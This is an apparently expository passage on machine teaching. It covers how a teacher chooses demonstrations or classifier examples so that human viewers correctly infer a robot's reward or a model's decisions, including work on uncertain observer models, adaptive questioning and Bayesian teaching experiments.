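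The two criteria can disagree partly because a teacher only has to rank the available examples correctly. On the three-patch road, observer models with β = 1 and β = 2 predict that 62 and 79 percent of people, respectively, will answer correctly. One of these predictions may be badly wrong, but both values lead the teacher to show a high-stakes road first if it can choose between the original muddy roads and the high-stakes ones.

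A model might predict people's answers well after ordinary examples and still make large errors in the few situations that the teacher picks, because the teacher searches for extremes. Among 21,216 driving situations, it selects the one that the model predicts will teach people the most. Some situations will rank high because they are informative, and others because the model overestimates what people notice.

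In Lage and colleagues' grid experiment, reward inference described the most accurate participants, but examples chosen for reward inference were no more helpful than examples chosen for imitation, even for those participants.

Using the hybrid as a teacher would also require a new target, because its exemplar half contains no weights. The teacher could maximize the probability that viewers predict the right path on a range of new roads. The hybrid gives crossing a score of 0 when the short detour is the only example, so the teacher would also have to show the robot crossing mud. It would therefore cover both strategies without a separate bonus.

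Patil and colleagues' study of line sorting, which tested a fitted model's choice of examples on new people, is a good template for testing such a teacher. A similar study of robots could fit the hybrid to the existing driving ratings, use it to choose examples for a new car, and compare them with examples chosen by reward inference alone. If every group also answered the same questions on roads where the models' predictions differ, the experiment would measure both how well each model predicts people's answers and how well its examples teach.

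## Choosing examples when the observer's way of inferring is unknown

An observer model fitted to the people in an experiment describes how they infer, but a new viewer may infer differently. The teacher can look for examples that work under many ways of inferring, or ask the viewer questions and adapt to the answers.

### How well examples carry over

Huang tested each teacher's series of driving examples on every kind of simulated observer, which gives some idea of how much less observers learn when the teacher wrongly guesses how they infer. The series chosen using physical distance transferred best to other kinds of observer. The exact observer learned the car's true weights from every series, including a random one that taught the approximate observers very little.

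Testing a series of examples on an exact observer is almost useless as a safety check because nearly any series passes. Examples chosen by physical distance may work well for other observers too, because they favor situations where a wrong objective would send the car along a visibly different path. That path will often also follow a different strategy or lose a lot of reward, so other observers notice the difference. Choosing examples by lost reward is less reliable across observers, since even a small sideways shift in the path can lose a lot of reward.

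Huang also tested observers who used the assumed rule but with τ or β off by a factor of two. Observers who were twice as cautious, with double the tolerance or half the sharpness, gave the true weights a probability close to zero whichever series they saw. Observers who were half as cautious tended to do well with every series chosen for an approximate model based on lost reward or physical distance, but they couldn't learn from the random series or the exact teacher's single example.

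On the muddy road, a factor of two matters much less. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 lowers the probability of m = 3 after the first two examples from 0.51 to 0.39. The difference probably comes from the number of candidates. Suppose a series of examples leaves each of 999 wrong candidates a thousandth as probable as the true one, so the true one has a probability of 0.50. For the unnormalized soft observer, halving β takes the square root of each ratio. Each wrong candidate is then about a thirtieth as probable as the true one, and the true one's probability falls to 0.03. Doubling β squares the ratios and raises the true one's probability to 0.999.

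Huang's way of setting τ and β may also exaggerate the collapse. She picked the values for which the teacher chose the most examples, which tends to favor observers who are only just teachable. Even so, the asymmetry is a reason to assume a cautious observer when in doubt. An observer who is quicker than the teacher assumed sees a few unnecessary examples, whereas a slower one may learn nothing.

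### Averaging over observers or guarding against the worst

Choosing whichever existing series carries over best is a crude way to hedge, because the teacher built each one for a single observer. It can instead search for a set S that does well across a whole list of observer models M. One option is to maximize the average:

Σ P(M) · P_M(θ* | S)

Here P_M(θ* | S) is the probability that observer M gives the true weights after seeing S, and P(M) is how probable the teacher considers that model. For a video that many people will watch, P(M) can be the share of the audience who infer that way. The other option is to maximize the score of whichever observer does worst:

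min over M of P_M(θ* | S)

The usual greedy procedure works with either target, but the teacher now has to predict and update the beliefs of every observer on the list. At each step, it chooses the situation with the best average or minimum across observers.

The delivery robot example shows how the two targets can conflict. Suppose the robot again earns 3.5 for passing a charger. The exact observer and the normalized soft observer with β = 1 know that chargers may matter and consider values of 0 and 3.5 for passing one equally likely. A third observer infers exactly but doesn't notice chargers. Each observer's score is the probability they give to the true values of the features they notice, so the third observer only needs to find m = 3.

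The teacher can show the ordinary pair of muddy roads or the high-stakes pair, which has two patches of mud and detours of 4 and 8 extra steps. It can also follow the high-stakes pair with a road that has a charger and no mud, where the robot takes a 6-step route past the charger instead of the direct 4-step route.

| Examples | Exact | Soft | Charger-blind | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
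| Ordinary pair | 0.50 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| High-stakes pair | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| High-stakes pair, then charger | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |

A teacher should choose the high-stakes pair over the ordinary one whatever it believes about the observer, because the high-stakes pair helps the soft observer and doesn't hurt the other two.

Deciding whether to include the charger is harder. Without it, no observer misreads anything, but none learns what a charger is worth, and the exact observer stays at 0.50. With it, the observers who notice chargers learn much more, but the charger-blind observer sees the robot waste two steps for no apparent reason and has no candidate objective left. The worst-case teacher leaves the charger out, as does the averaging teacher if the three observers are equally common. The averaging teacher includes it if fewer than about 28 percent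 of observers are charger-blind and the rest are split equally between exact and soft observers.

These results depend heavily on which observers are on the list. Suppose the charger-blind observer uses the soft likelihood instead of the exact rule. The charger road then leaves this observer's beliefs about mud unchanged, so m = 3 keeps its probability of 0.77 from after the high-stakes pair. The third set now has the best average and the best worst case, which reverses the worst-case teacher's decision. The new list is also more realistic, because a real person wouldn't be left with no belief at all, so showing the charger on a road of its own looks like the better choice for real viewers.

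The scores also overstate how well the charger-blind observer understands the robot's objective. After the high-stakes pair, this observer gets a perfect score despite knowing only about mud, but will predict the wrong route on the next street with a charger. Scoring predictions on a range of new roads would reveal this error.

A worst-case teacher also has trouble if the list of possible observers includes one who learns almost nothing from any example. An observer with β = 0.1 gives m = 3 a probability of 0.34 after either pair of muddy roads, so the minimum score hardly changes and the teacher has almost no basis for choosing between the pairs. Huang's cautious observers would have the same effect in the driving simulator. One remedy is to compare each observer's score with the best score that any available set of examples could produce for that observer, and choose the set that makes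 the largest shortfall as small as possible. An observer whom no example can help then no longer determines which examples everyone else sees.

Taking the minimum across observers also weakens greedy selection. If every observer permanently rules out candidates, the guarantee for greedy sets still holds for the average number of wrong candidates eliminated, because a weighted sum of submodular functions is submodular, but the minimum of such functions generally isn't. An example that helps only one observer may leave the minimum unchanged, in which case the greedy teacher gains nothing by showing it, even if a second example would have helped the others.

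### Robustness to new surroundings

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* addresses a different problem, which is how to help a learner infer a reward function that still works in environments the learner hasn't seen. In simulation, Larian and colleagues generated 50 grid worlds with the same reward weights but different layouts, kept 10 of them for testing, and repeated the process ten times. When their teacher chose the environments and the feedback, learners lost no reward in the unseen grid worlds. Learners who received the same amount of feedback, spread at random across environments, lost substantially more.

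Every learner was an inverse reinforcement learning program. The teacher assumes that each example imposes its half-spaces in full, and it counts two half-spaces with the same direction as one. Like Lee and colleagues' particle filter, it would therefore treat the short-detour road and its high-stakes version as interchangeable, although the second is much better for a soft observer. Varied surroundings are still useful when people are learning, but they don't protect against a wrong observer model.

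### Finding out how the viewer infers

A teacher needs some information about the observer to list the possibilities and give them sensible probabilities. *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) considers a teacher who doesn't know the constraints its learner works under. Without feedback, this teacher can generally do no better than one that ignores the constraints. The paper therefore has the teacher start with demonstrations that ignore any constraints, observe how the learner then behaves, and adjust the demonstrations in each later round. The learner is an algorithm that acts for itself, whereas a person who only watches a robot would have to reveal what they have learned through predictions.

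Each prediction can change the teacher's opinion of how the person infers:

P(M | a₁, …, a_k) ∝ P(M) · Π P(a_i | examples so far, M)

where a₁ to a_k are the person's answers. This is Bayes' rule again, with observer models in place of reward weights. An adaptive lesson then goes as follows:

1. Start with a probability for each observer model, and show the example with the best average score.
2. Ask for a prediction on a road where the models expect different answers.
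3. Update the probability of each model, along with what each model implies the person now believes.
4. Choose the next example with the new probabilities, and repeat.

Lee and colleagues' particle filter already uses test answers to track a person's beliefs about the weights. Here the answers must also show how the person updates those beliefs.

Wang, Wu and Goodman (2022), in *Know Thy Student*, argue that a teacher should diagnose the student before teaching. In one of their two scenarios, the student learns from scratch and the teacher has to estimate the settings of its learning algorithm. In the other, the student has already explored part of an environment, and the teacher has to find the gaps in its knowledge and avoid demonstrations that repeat what it knows. Their experiments support diagnosing first, but the students were programs, not people.

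Diagnosing how an observer infers can matter even before the first example. The short and long detours are equally good first examples for a soft observer who considers the three mud penalties equally likely, since either one raises the probability of m = 3 to 0.37. But for someone who doubts that robots care about mud, and starts with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the short detour raises the probability of m = 3 from 0.30 to 0.46, while the long one lowers it to 0.27. Asking about the short-detour road before showing any examples would help the teacher choose between the two detours.

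### Teaching people an average rent

*Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners* (2018) works out the value of asking in a task simple enough to solve on paper. A student has to learn the average μ* of some quantity. The student starts with a guess g, gives it as much weight as k examples, and averages it with each example x:

new guess = (k · g + x) / (k + 1)

A teacher who knows g and k can set the new guess equal to μ* and solve for x:

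x = μ* + k(μ* − g)

Suppose the average rent in a city is $1,000, the student guesses $800, and k is 1. The teacher shows a rent of $1,200. The student averages the two numbers and gets the correct answer, $1,000, after one example.

Now suppose the teacher wrongly believes that the student's guess is $600. It shows $1,400, and the student's guess becomes $1,100. The teacher believes the guess is now $1,000, so it shows $1,000 from then on. After n examples the student's error is 200 / (n + 1) dollars, or $10 after 19 examples. In general, when the teacher's model of the student is wrong, a lesson that should have taken one example instead approaches the right answer without ever reaching it. The paper shows that the same happens when the teacher is wrong about k, or about the student's whole updating rule.

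Asking for the student's current guess before every example fixes much of this. If the teacher was wrong only about g, one honest answer is enough. If the teacher is also wrong about the updating rule, each answer still lets them correct the error that remains after the last example. Suppose the student moves a quarter of the way toward each example, while the teacher expects them to move halfway. The first rent of $1,200 moves the guess from $800 to $900. A teacher who asks then shows $1,100, which moves the guess to $950, while a teacher who doesn't ask shows $1,000, which moves it only to $925. In the paper's simulation, which included noisy answers, the teacher who asked needed 4 examples to reach the accuracy that the teacher who didn't ask reached after 20.

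The researchers then taught 62 engineering students the average rent in three unnamed American cities. Students guessed the average and then saw one rent, repeating this until their guess was within $50 of the true average or 30 rounds had passed. One group saw rents computed from their latest guess. Another saw rents from a teacher that estimated where the students had started, using only their first three guesses. The last group saw random rents.

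Students whose teacher used every guess had significantly smaller errors than both other groups, after 8 rounds and after 30. Students whose teacher stopped using their guesses had errors closer to those of students given random examples than to those of students with the interactive teacher. Every group had to guess in every round, so practice at guessing can't explain the difference. The study rules out practice more clearly than Lee and colleagues' experiment with the particle filter, in which the open group took no tests during its lessons.

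However, the result doesn't transfer directly to robots. The interactive teacher made up rents that deliberately overshot the average and presented them as real. A robot's teacher shows only what the robot would really do, so the closest it can come is to choose a one-sided example, such as a detour around mud for someone who thinks the robot ignores it. The students could also state their belief as a single number. A person who has watched a car can't report five weights, and their choice between two routes reveals far less about their belief than a guess in dollars does.

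### Which learners are worth watching

*Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018) examines when observing the learner's current hypothesis speeds up teaching, assuming the teacher already knows the learner's rule for choosing hypotheses. It studies learners who always hold one hypothesis consistent with every example so far. If such a learner picks among the remaining hypotheses at random, or by a fixed overall preference, observation doesn't help, because the teacher can work out which hypotheses remain without it.

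Watching the learner does help if the learner prefers hypotheses close to the current one. Suppose viewers of the muddy roads move to the nearest value of m that fits what they have seen. Someone who holds m = 5 needs only the long detour example, because the robot's crossing rules out 5 and 3 is closer than 1. Someone who holds m = 1 needs only the short detour example, which rules out 1 and leaves 3 as the nearest value. A teacher who knows a viewer's current guess can therefore get them to m = 3 with one example, while a teacher who doesn't know must show both. Neither viewer has ruled out every wrong value after one example, so a teacher who wants certainty still needs both examples. The paper supports its teaching algorithms with simulations and user studies.

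Cicalese, Filho and colleagues, in *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour*, assume much less about the learner. They treat it as a black box that returns some hypothesis consistent with the examples, and in the basic version, it may pick the least helpful one. They also allow for a learner who can't represent the true hypothesis, like a viewer who doesn't notice chargers, and have the teacher aim for the best approximation that learner can represent. They prove better guarantees for learners who move smoothly from one hypothesis to a nearby one, or who choose at random among the consistent ones. They tested their basic teacher on real datasets, but not with human learners.

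### When the teacher's picture of the viewer goes out of date

Even a correct observer model gives wrong predictions if the observer has seen things the teacher doesn't know about. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) call this teacher-model drift and measure it in bits, where one bit is enough information to halve the set of remaining candidates.

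Suppose an exact observer has already seen the delivery robot take a short detour outside their house. The observer has two candidates left, but the teacher still assumes three, so the drift is log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. The teacher now shows the short detour, expecting it to deliver 0.58 bits, but the observer learns nothing. Mirenzi and Admoni prove that an example gives an exact observer at least the bits the teacher expects minus the drift, which is 0 here. If the observer had first said they knew the robot takes short detours, the teacher would have moved on to the long one.

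In their own setting, the roles are reversed and people teach a robot. In simulations, four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons. To reach a set level of accuracy, they needed about 1.1 rounds per reward feature, compared with 0.8 for teachers who always knew what the learner believed. When the learner opened each turn with a statement chosen to correct that teacher's idea of what it believed, the figure fell to about 0.95.

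In one study, 101 people each taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, alternating with a hidden computer teacher. The corrective statements brought the robot's final beliefs closer to the true reward than either no statements or statements that only summarized what the robot believed. Both effects were small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations respectively. So people can make some use of a learner's statements about itself. The study didn't test whether people learning about a robot can produce equally useful statements, which would require them to guess what the teacher thinks they know.

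Qian and Unhelkar (2022) studied letting viewers ask for examples, which demands less of the viewers. Someone who can't tell how the robot weighs a long detour against mud can ask for an example that shows it. But a viewer who has never noticed the chargers won't ask about them, so requests can't replace the teacher's own questions.

### What a question costs

Every question takes time that the teacher could have used for another example, and some questions need many answers to resolve. Suppose the teacher wants to know whether a viewer has β = 1 or β = 2. After the ordinary pair, a viewer with β = 1 predicts the right route on the three-patch road 62 percent of the time, and one with β = 2 does so 79 percent of the time. If the teacher starts with even odds and the answers are independent, it needs about 30 answers on average before one value is ten times as probable as the other. That is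 three times as long as the longest lesson Huang and colleagues allowed. The questions would also be wasted, because the teacher prefers the high-stakes roads at either value.

Finding out whether a viewer notices chargers takes far fewer questions. After one example of the robot walking past a charger on a road without mud, a soft observer who notices chargers gives a probability of 0.73 that it will do so again, while one who doesn't notice them gives 0.12. About three answers are enough to reach the same ten-to-one odds, and the result changes what the teacher should show next. Asking about a charger may also draw the viewer's attention to it, which helps the viewer but makes the measurement slightly less reliable.

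Planning could make this trade-off explicit. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein's paper on policy summarization, in *ToM4AI 2025* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), describes a method that plans a whole series of demonstrations by simulating how a Bayesian viewer would interpret them. A planner of this kind could treat the observer model as another unknown and include questions among its possible actions. It would then ask a question only when the answer was likely to improve the rest of the lesson more than another example would.

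For the delivery robot, the best time to ask is fairly early. Two showings of the high-stakes pair bring a soft observer's probability for m = 3 to 0.96, and a third raises it only to 0.99. Using the last two places for questions about chargers instead leaves this probability at most 0.04 lower, and may reveal that the observer understands the robot differently than the teacher assumed.

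## Bayesian teaching as a way to explain machine-learned models

The observers described so far treat every example as something the robot happened to do, even though a teacher picked the road. An observer who knows this can also learn from the teacher's choice. If the delivery robot were willing to walk 4 extra steps around a patch of mud, a helpful teacher would probably have shown that, so a 2-step detour suggests that the penalty for mud is too small to justify a 4-step detour.

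Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, turned this idea into a model of teaching and learning from examples. The general approach is called Bayesian teaching. It works for any target that a learner can have beliefs about, so researchers have also used it to explain classifiers, which are programs that learn from labeled data to sort new cases into categories.

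### Teachers and learners who think about each other

The teacher wants to convey a hypothesis h, and shows an example (or set of examples) d with this probability:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favors the examples that work best. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit h. When α is very large, the teacher always picks the best example, as the greedy teacher in the driving study aims to do. Shafto and colleagues use α = 1, so an example that leaves the learner twice as confident in h is twice as likely to appear. They argue that always picking the best example is fragile because the teacher may be wrong about what the learner believes.

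A learner who knows this uses the teacher's choice as the likelihood in Bayes' rule:

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) P(h)

Each formula depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a learner who thinks the examples are chosen at random, work out what a teacher would show that learner, then work out what a learner who expects such a teacher would conclude, and so on until the probabilities stop changing. There can be several solutions, and the starting point determines which one the procedure reaches. Shafto and colleagues claim only that people's answers should resemble the result, not that people run through this loop in their heads.

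### One round on the muddy road

Suppose the teacher can show the empty road, the short detour or the long detour, and the learner initially considers the three mud penalties equally likely.

1. A learner who thinks the robot came across its road by chance reasons like the exact observer. If m = 3, the three roads would leave this learner's belief in the true value at 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2. If m = 5, the figures would be 1/3, 1/2 and 1, because only a robot with m = 5 walks around the mud on the long-detour road.
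2. At α = 1, the teacher shows each road in proportion to these beliefs, which gives the probabilities in the table.
3. A learner who expects such a teacher sees the robot go round on the short-detour road. The teacher would have picked this road with probability 0.375 if m = 3 and 0.273 if m = 5. The learner therefore gives m = 3 a probability of 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.273), or 0.58, instead of 0.50.

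| Road the teacher shows | If m = 1 | If m = 3 | If m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Short detour | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Long detour | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

A second round raises the 0.58 to 0.60, and with further rounds it levels off at 0.61. After one round, even the empty road raises the probability of m = 3 from 0.33 to 0.41, because a teacher conveying m = 1 or m = 5 had a decisive road available and would more often have used it.

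These gains are modest because a teacher with α = 1 often shows second-best examples. If α is very large, a teacher conveying m = 5 always shows the long detour, so one short detour makes the learner certain that m = 3 without a second example.

### Do people teach and learn this way?

In the first of three experiments by Shafto and colleagues, 73 students played a game about rectangles hidden on a board. Some knew where the rectangle was and marked two points to help someone else find it, and the computer showed whether each point was inside or outside. After adjusting for area, 87 percent of their inside points were in the corners, and 97 percent of their outside points were close to the edge. A learner who treats points as random needs six well-placed ones to be certain of a rectangle, while one who expects a helpful teacher can make a strong guess from two.

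Learners who believed a teacher had placed two points inside a rectangle did tend to draw it with those points in the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not. But when one point was inside and the other outside, learners who hadn't first played the teacher put the inside point in a corner less often than chance, contrary to the model's prediction.

The second experiment is the best test of whether people reason about the teacher, because it varied people's beliefs about how the examples were chosen separately from the examples themselves. First, 28 students chose three of 27 lines of different lengths to teach someone the range. Nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line. Then 84 other people saw three lines and rated how likely lines of various lengths were to belong to the same category. Some saw lines a teacher had chosen, and others saw random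 lines. Half of each group heard that a teacher had chosen the lines, and the other half heard that they were random. People who believed a teacher had chosen the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths (p < 0.005).

In the third experiment, 86 students taught or learned which of three variables caused which. The teachers' choices of demonstrations correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.97. The learners' results were less consistent. When a demonstration had an unexpected result, only those who had earlier been teachers used the teacher's intentions to interpret it.

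Across the first and third experiments, people who taught before learning showed all seven effects the model predicted for learners, while people who only learned showed four. Shafto and colleagues suggest that teaching lets people remember which examples they would use, so they don't have to work this out later. They also write that learners without a teacher showed none of the effects, but one of their comparisons in the third experiment found one (p < 0.05). The evidence that people choose helpful examples is stronger than the evidence that they draw the right conclusions from someone else's choice. Someone watching a robot has probably never had to teach its objective, and so is closer to the people who only learned.

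### Showing a task instead of just doing it

Human teachers can also change the behavior they demonstrate. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues apply the same formula to whole paths. A person showing a task picks a path with probability proportional to how strongly it would convince an observer of the right reward function, if the observer thought the person was simply doing the task.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the other half earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after watching them. Both groups revealed the goal by ending there, but people with a partner more often took the route that ruled out the other goals early, on 1.82 of every three relevant trials compared with 1.05 for the others. The model did not predict that they would also swerve more on the way to the third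 goal.

The second experiment used three colors of tile. Each color was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. Among the 58 people analyzed, those showing the task visited a wider variety of safe colors than those just doing it, and they returned to places they had already been 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times. Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard IRL program, which searches for the weights that make a path most probable and does not account for teaching. Overall, it recovered the true weights better from the paths of people showing the task.

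So a learner can benefit from teaching without knowing they are being taught. But these people could loop over safe tiles without losing points, and the two groups earned about the same number of points. The delivery robot loses reward with every step. If it walked in circles to draw attention to some mud, an exact observer would find no mud penalty that made the circles worthwhile. A robot's teacher therefore has good reason to choose only the road and not change how the robot behaves on it.

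### Assuming a teacher who isn't there

A learner can also wrongly assume that a person is teaching it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied a robot that learns from a person without knowing whether the person is teaching. A literal robot assumes that the person is just doing the task, while a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is choosing informative behavior.

A literal robot with a person who is teaching provably does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a person who isn't. The proof compares both pairs with a literal robot and a person who isn't teaching. If that person teaches the literal robot instead, the pair does at least as well as before, because teaching means choosing behavior that works at least as well for such a robot. Switching to a pedagogic robot while the person still isn't teaching can't improve the result, because the literal robot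 already makes the best use of behavior that isn't teaching.

The same pattern holds in the muddy-road example. The table gives the learner's average distance from the truth, −log P(θ*), after one example, when the three mud penalties are equally common (lower is better).

| Who picks the road | Learner assumes chance | Learner assumes a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with α = 1 | 0.524 | 0.516 |
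| Chance | 0.674 | 0.684 |

Here the teacher's choice matters far more than what the learner assumes about it. The learner's assumption matters much more when α is very large. If there is a teacher, expecting one then lowers the average distance from 0.23 to 0. But the same expectation can mislead the learner if a robot with m = 5 comes across the short-detour road by chance and goes round. A learner who assumes the robot met the road by chance gives m = 5 a probability of 1/2, while one who expects such a teacher is wrongly certain that m = 3.

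Milli and Dragan tested their result on the paths from Ho and colleagues' second experiment. As the proof predicts, the literal robot did better with people who were teaching than the pedagogic robot did with people who weren't. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better when both robots learned from people who were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't significant. The pedagogic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

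Part of the reason is that people vary. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70 percent of the people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal robot, so real people must also depart from the model in other ways.

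Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people didn't help either. Milli and Dragan illustrate why with nine invented observations. One model makes the observations four times as probable as another does, but gives their true causes a lower joint probability, 0.125 compared with 0.148. (The paper prints an exponent of 3 instead of 2 in the second figure, which would make it 0.099 and reverse the conclusion. The correct value supports their claim.)

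### What carries over to human viewers

When a robot teaches a person, the person has to guess whether anybody is teaching. Milli and Dragan's proof is only a rough guide here, because it assumes a learner who makes the best possible use of the examples, which people don't. But Shafto and colleagues' line experiment included people in this position. They saw random lines but heard that a teacher had chosen them, and they accepted a narrower range of lengths than the other three groups. This makes sense, because a teacher would have included the extremes, so three lines of similar length suggest that the whole category is narrow.

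The same reasoning might explain why people in the driving study did so badly on strategies they hadn't seen. Someone who watches three clips of a car merging behind others, and believes that a teacher chose them, could reasonably conclude that the car never merges in front, since a helpful teacher would have shown that too. Shafto and colleagues describe related work in which preschool children explored less after a knowledgeable teacher's demonstration, but not after the same demonstration by someone without that knowledge. Researchers could test whether this explains the driving results by showing everyone the same clips and telling only half the viewers that a teacher chose them.

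Unlike Milli and Dragan's robot, a robot's teacher knows how it chose the examples and can tell the viewer. This helps only if the viewer can also guess which examples were available. If the teacher has no recording of the long-detour road, a short detour is no longer evidence against m = 5. It seems safest for the teacher to choose examples that work for a literal viewer and treat anything the viewer infers from the choice itself as a bonus.

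### Choosing pictures to explain a classifier

To explain a classifier, the teacher chooses examples that convey a decision instead of a set of reward weights, usually from the classifier's training data. *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching* (2016) had already applied the approach to topic models, which find themes in collections of documents. The best teaching documents differed from typical ones and helped most when the learner saw only a few.

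Yang and Shafto (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, proposed explaining machine-learned models with a small, well-chosen subset of their data. The main practical obstacle they identify is the number of possible subsets. With about 1,000 pictures in each of two categories, there are roughly 250 billion ways to pick two from each.

Some explanations show what a classifier has learned about a whole category. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes an earlier study of this kind, which tested whether three training pictures per category helped people predict the classifier's choice between two categories. Other explanations address a single decision, such as why the classifier labeled a picture of a barn as a flagpole.

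For a single decision, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, use this version of the formula:

P_teacher(examples | decision, picture) ∝ f(decision | picture, examples)

The function f models the viewer by giving the probability that someone who had seen the examples would label the picture as the classifier did. Because f must take photographs as input, a short formula with a β or a τ isn't enough. Yang and colleagues use ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, with a new final layer that outputs probabilities. To choose examples, they use the same network, with the same learned parameters, as both the classifier and the model of the viewer.

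The teacher shows two pictures from each of the two categories. It can also treat each pixel as an example and calculate which parts of a picture would lead the stand-in to the classifier's decision. This produces a saliency map, which highlights those parts. The calculation is identical to an existing method called Randomized Input Sampling for Explanations.

### People expect a classifier to agree with them

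Yang and colleagues recruited 656 people online and kept 631. Each saw 150 pictures and guessed which of two categories "a robot" had chosen for each, with no feedback. The robot was a classifier that had labeled 50 of the pictures correctly and 100 incorrectly. Some people saw only the picture and the category names, while others also saw examples, saliency maps or both. The main comparison is between 76 people who got no explanation and 66 who got helpful examples and maps.

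| Correct predictions | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All pictures | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the classifier would label pictures as they would, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. A person who recognized every picture and always projected would predict the classifier's answers with 100 percent accuracy when it was right and 0 percent when it was wrong. Projection was stronger for familiar categories, as people predicted the classifier's correct answers better and its mistakes worse on categories that raters found easy to tell apart. Projection is a prior. In the muddy road example, someone who would walk straight through the mud may start out expecting the robot to do so too.

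The overall improvement depends on the unusual mix of pictures. Explanations lowered people's accuracy by about 6 percentage points when the classifier was right and raised it by about 11 when the classifier was wrong. If these effects were the same for other mixes, explanations would raise people's overall accuracy only when the classifier was wrong more than about 36 percent of the time. With a classifier that was right 90 percent of the time, people's accuracy would fall from 80 to 75 percent, though explanations could still be worthwhile for someone whose job is to catch mistakes.

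The chosen examples also don't seem to have helped people spot mistakes. Across all the groups, Yang and colleagues found that saliency maps multiplied the odds of predicting a mistake by about 1.5 and cut the odds of predicting a correct answer by a little over 40 percent. Showing examples had no significant effect in either case. Compared with "random" examples, helpful ones roughly doubled the odds of a correct prediction when the classifier was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong.

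Even the advantage over random examples needs careful interpretation, because the researchers picked the "random" sets so that the stand-in's probability of agreeing with the classifier was spread evenly from 0 to 1. About half of the sets should therefore have made the stand-in more likely to disagree with the classifier than to agree. The comparison shows that people do better with examples that lead the stand-in to agree with the classifier than with a mixture that includes misleading ones. Pictures drawn at random from each category would have been a more natural baseline.

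### Has anyone checked the stand-in against people?

Yang and colleagues compared the stand-in's ratings of the examples with the predictions of the 419 people who saw them. People predicted the classifier's correct answers better when the stand-in rated the examples as more convincing. When the classifier was wrong, the researchers found no relationship between the ratings and how well people predicted its answers (p = 0.89). In a separate study, people preferred the examples that the stand-in rated as helpful slightly over random ones and clearly over misleading ones.

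Yang and colleagues conclude that their teacher is well calibrated to people, but this holds only for the classifier's correct decisions. The teacher's failure on the classifier's mistakes is serious because people who project their own beliefs onto the classifier already predict its correct decisions well and need help mainly with its mistakes.

A likely reason is that the stand-in uses the classifier's own features. If those features make a barn look like a flagpole, a few examples will easily lead the stand-in to label it a flagpole, but a person still sees a barn. The formula also leaves out projection. It calculates how the stand-in would classify the picture, whereas the person has to predict how the classifier would, and starts with a strong opinion of their own.

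*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021) applied a similar design to the diagnosis of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. For each image, the teacher drew random sets of four examples and kept one that was almost certain, under its learner model, to convey the classifier's diagnosis. Participants saw the image, the four examples and a saliency map for each of the five. They could reliably predict the classifier's diagnosis and tell when a pneumothorax was present.

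This second result held after controlling for people's own diagnoses. The control is important because anyone who reads the images well can predict an accurate classifier by assuming it agrees with them. People therefore knew something about the classifier beyond their own opinion of the image. But the result doesn't test the learner model, which would require checking whether people predicted the classifier better when the model rated the examples as more convincing.

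The observer models for driving aren't well validated either, but researchers can at least see the models' assumptions and change them one at a time. With a network, a better stand-in might be one that differs from the classifier, or one fitted to people's predictions about the classifier. A useful experiment would use several stand-ins to choose examples for the same mistaken decisions, show each set to a separate group of people, show another group ordinary pictures from each category, and compare how often each group predicted the mistakes.
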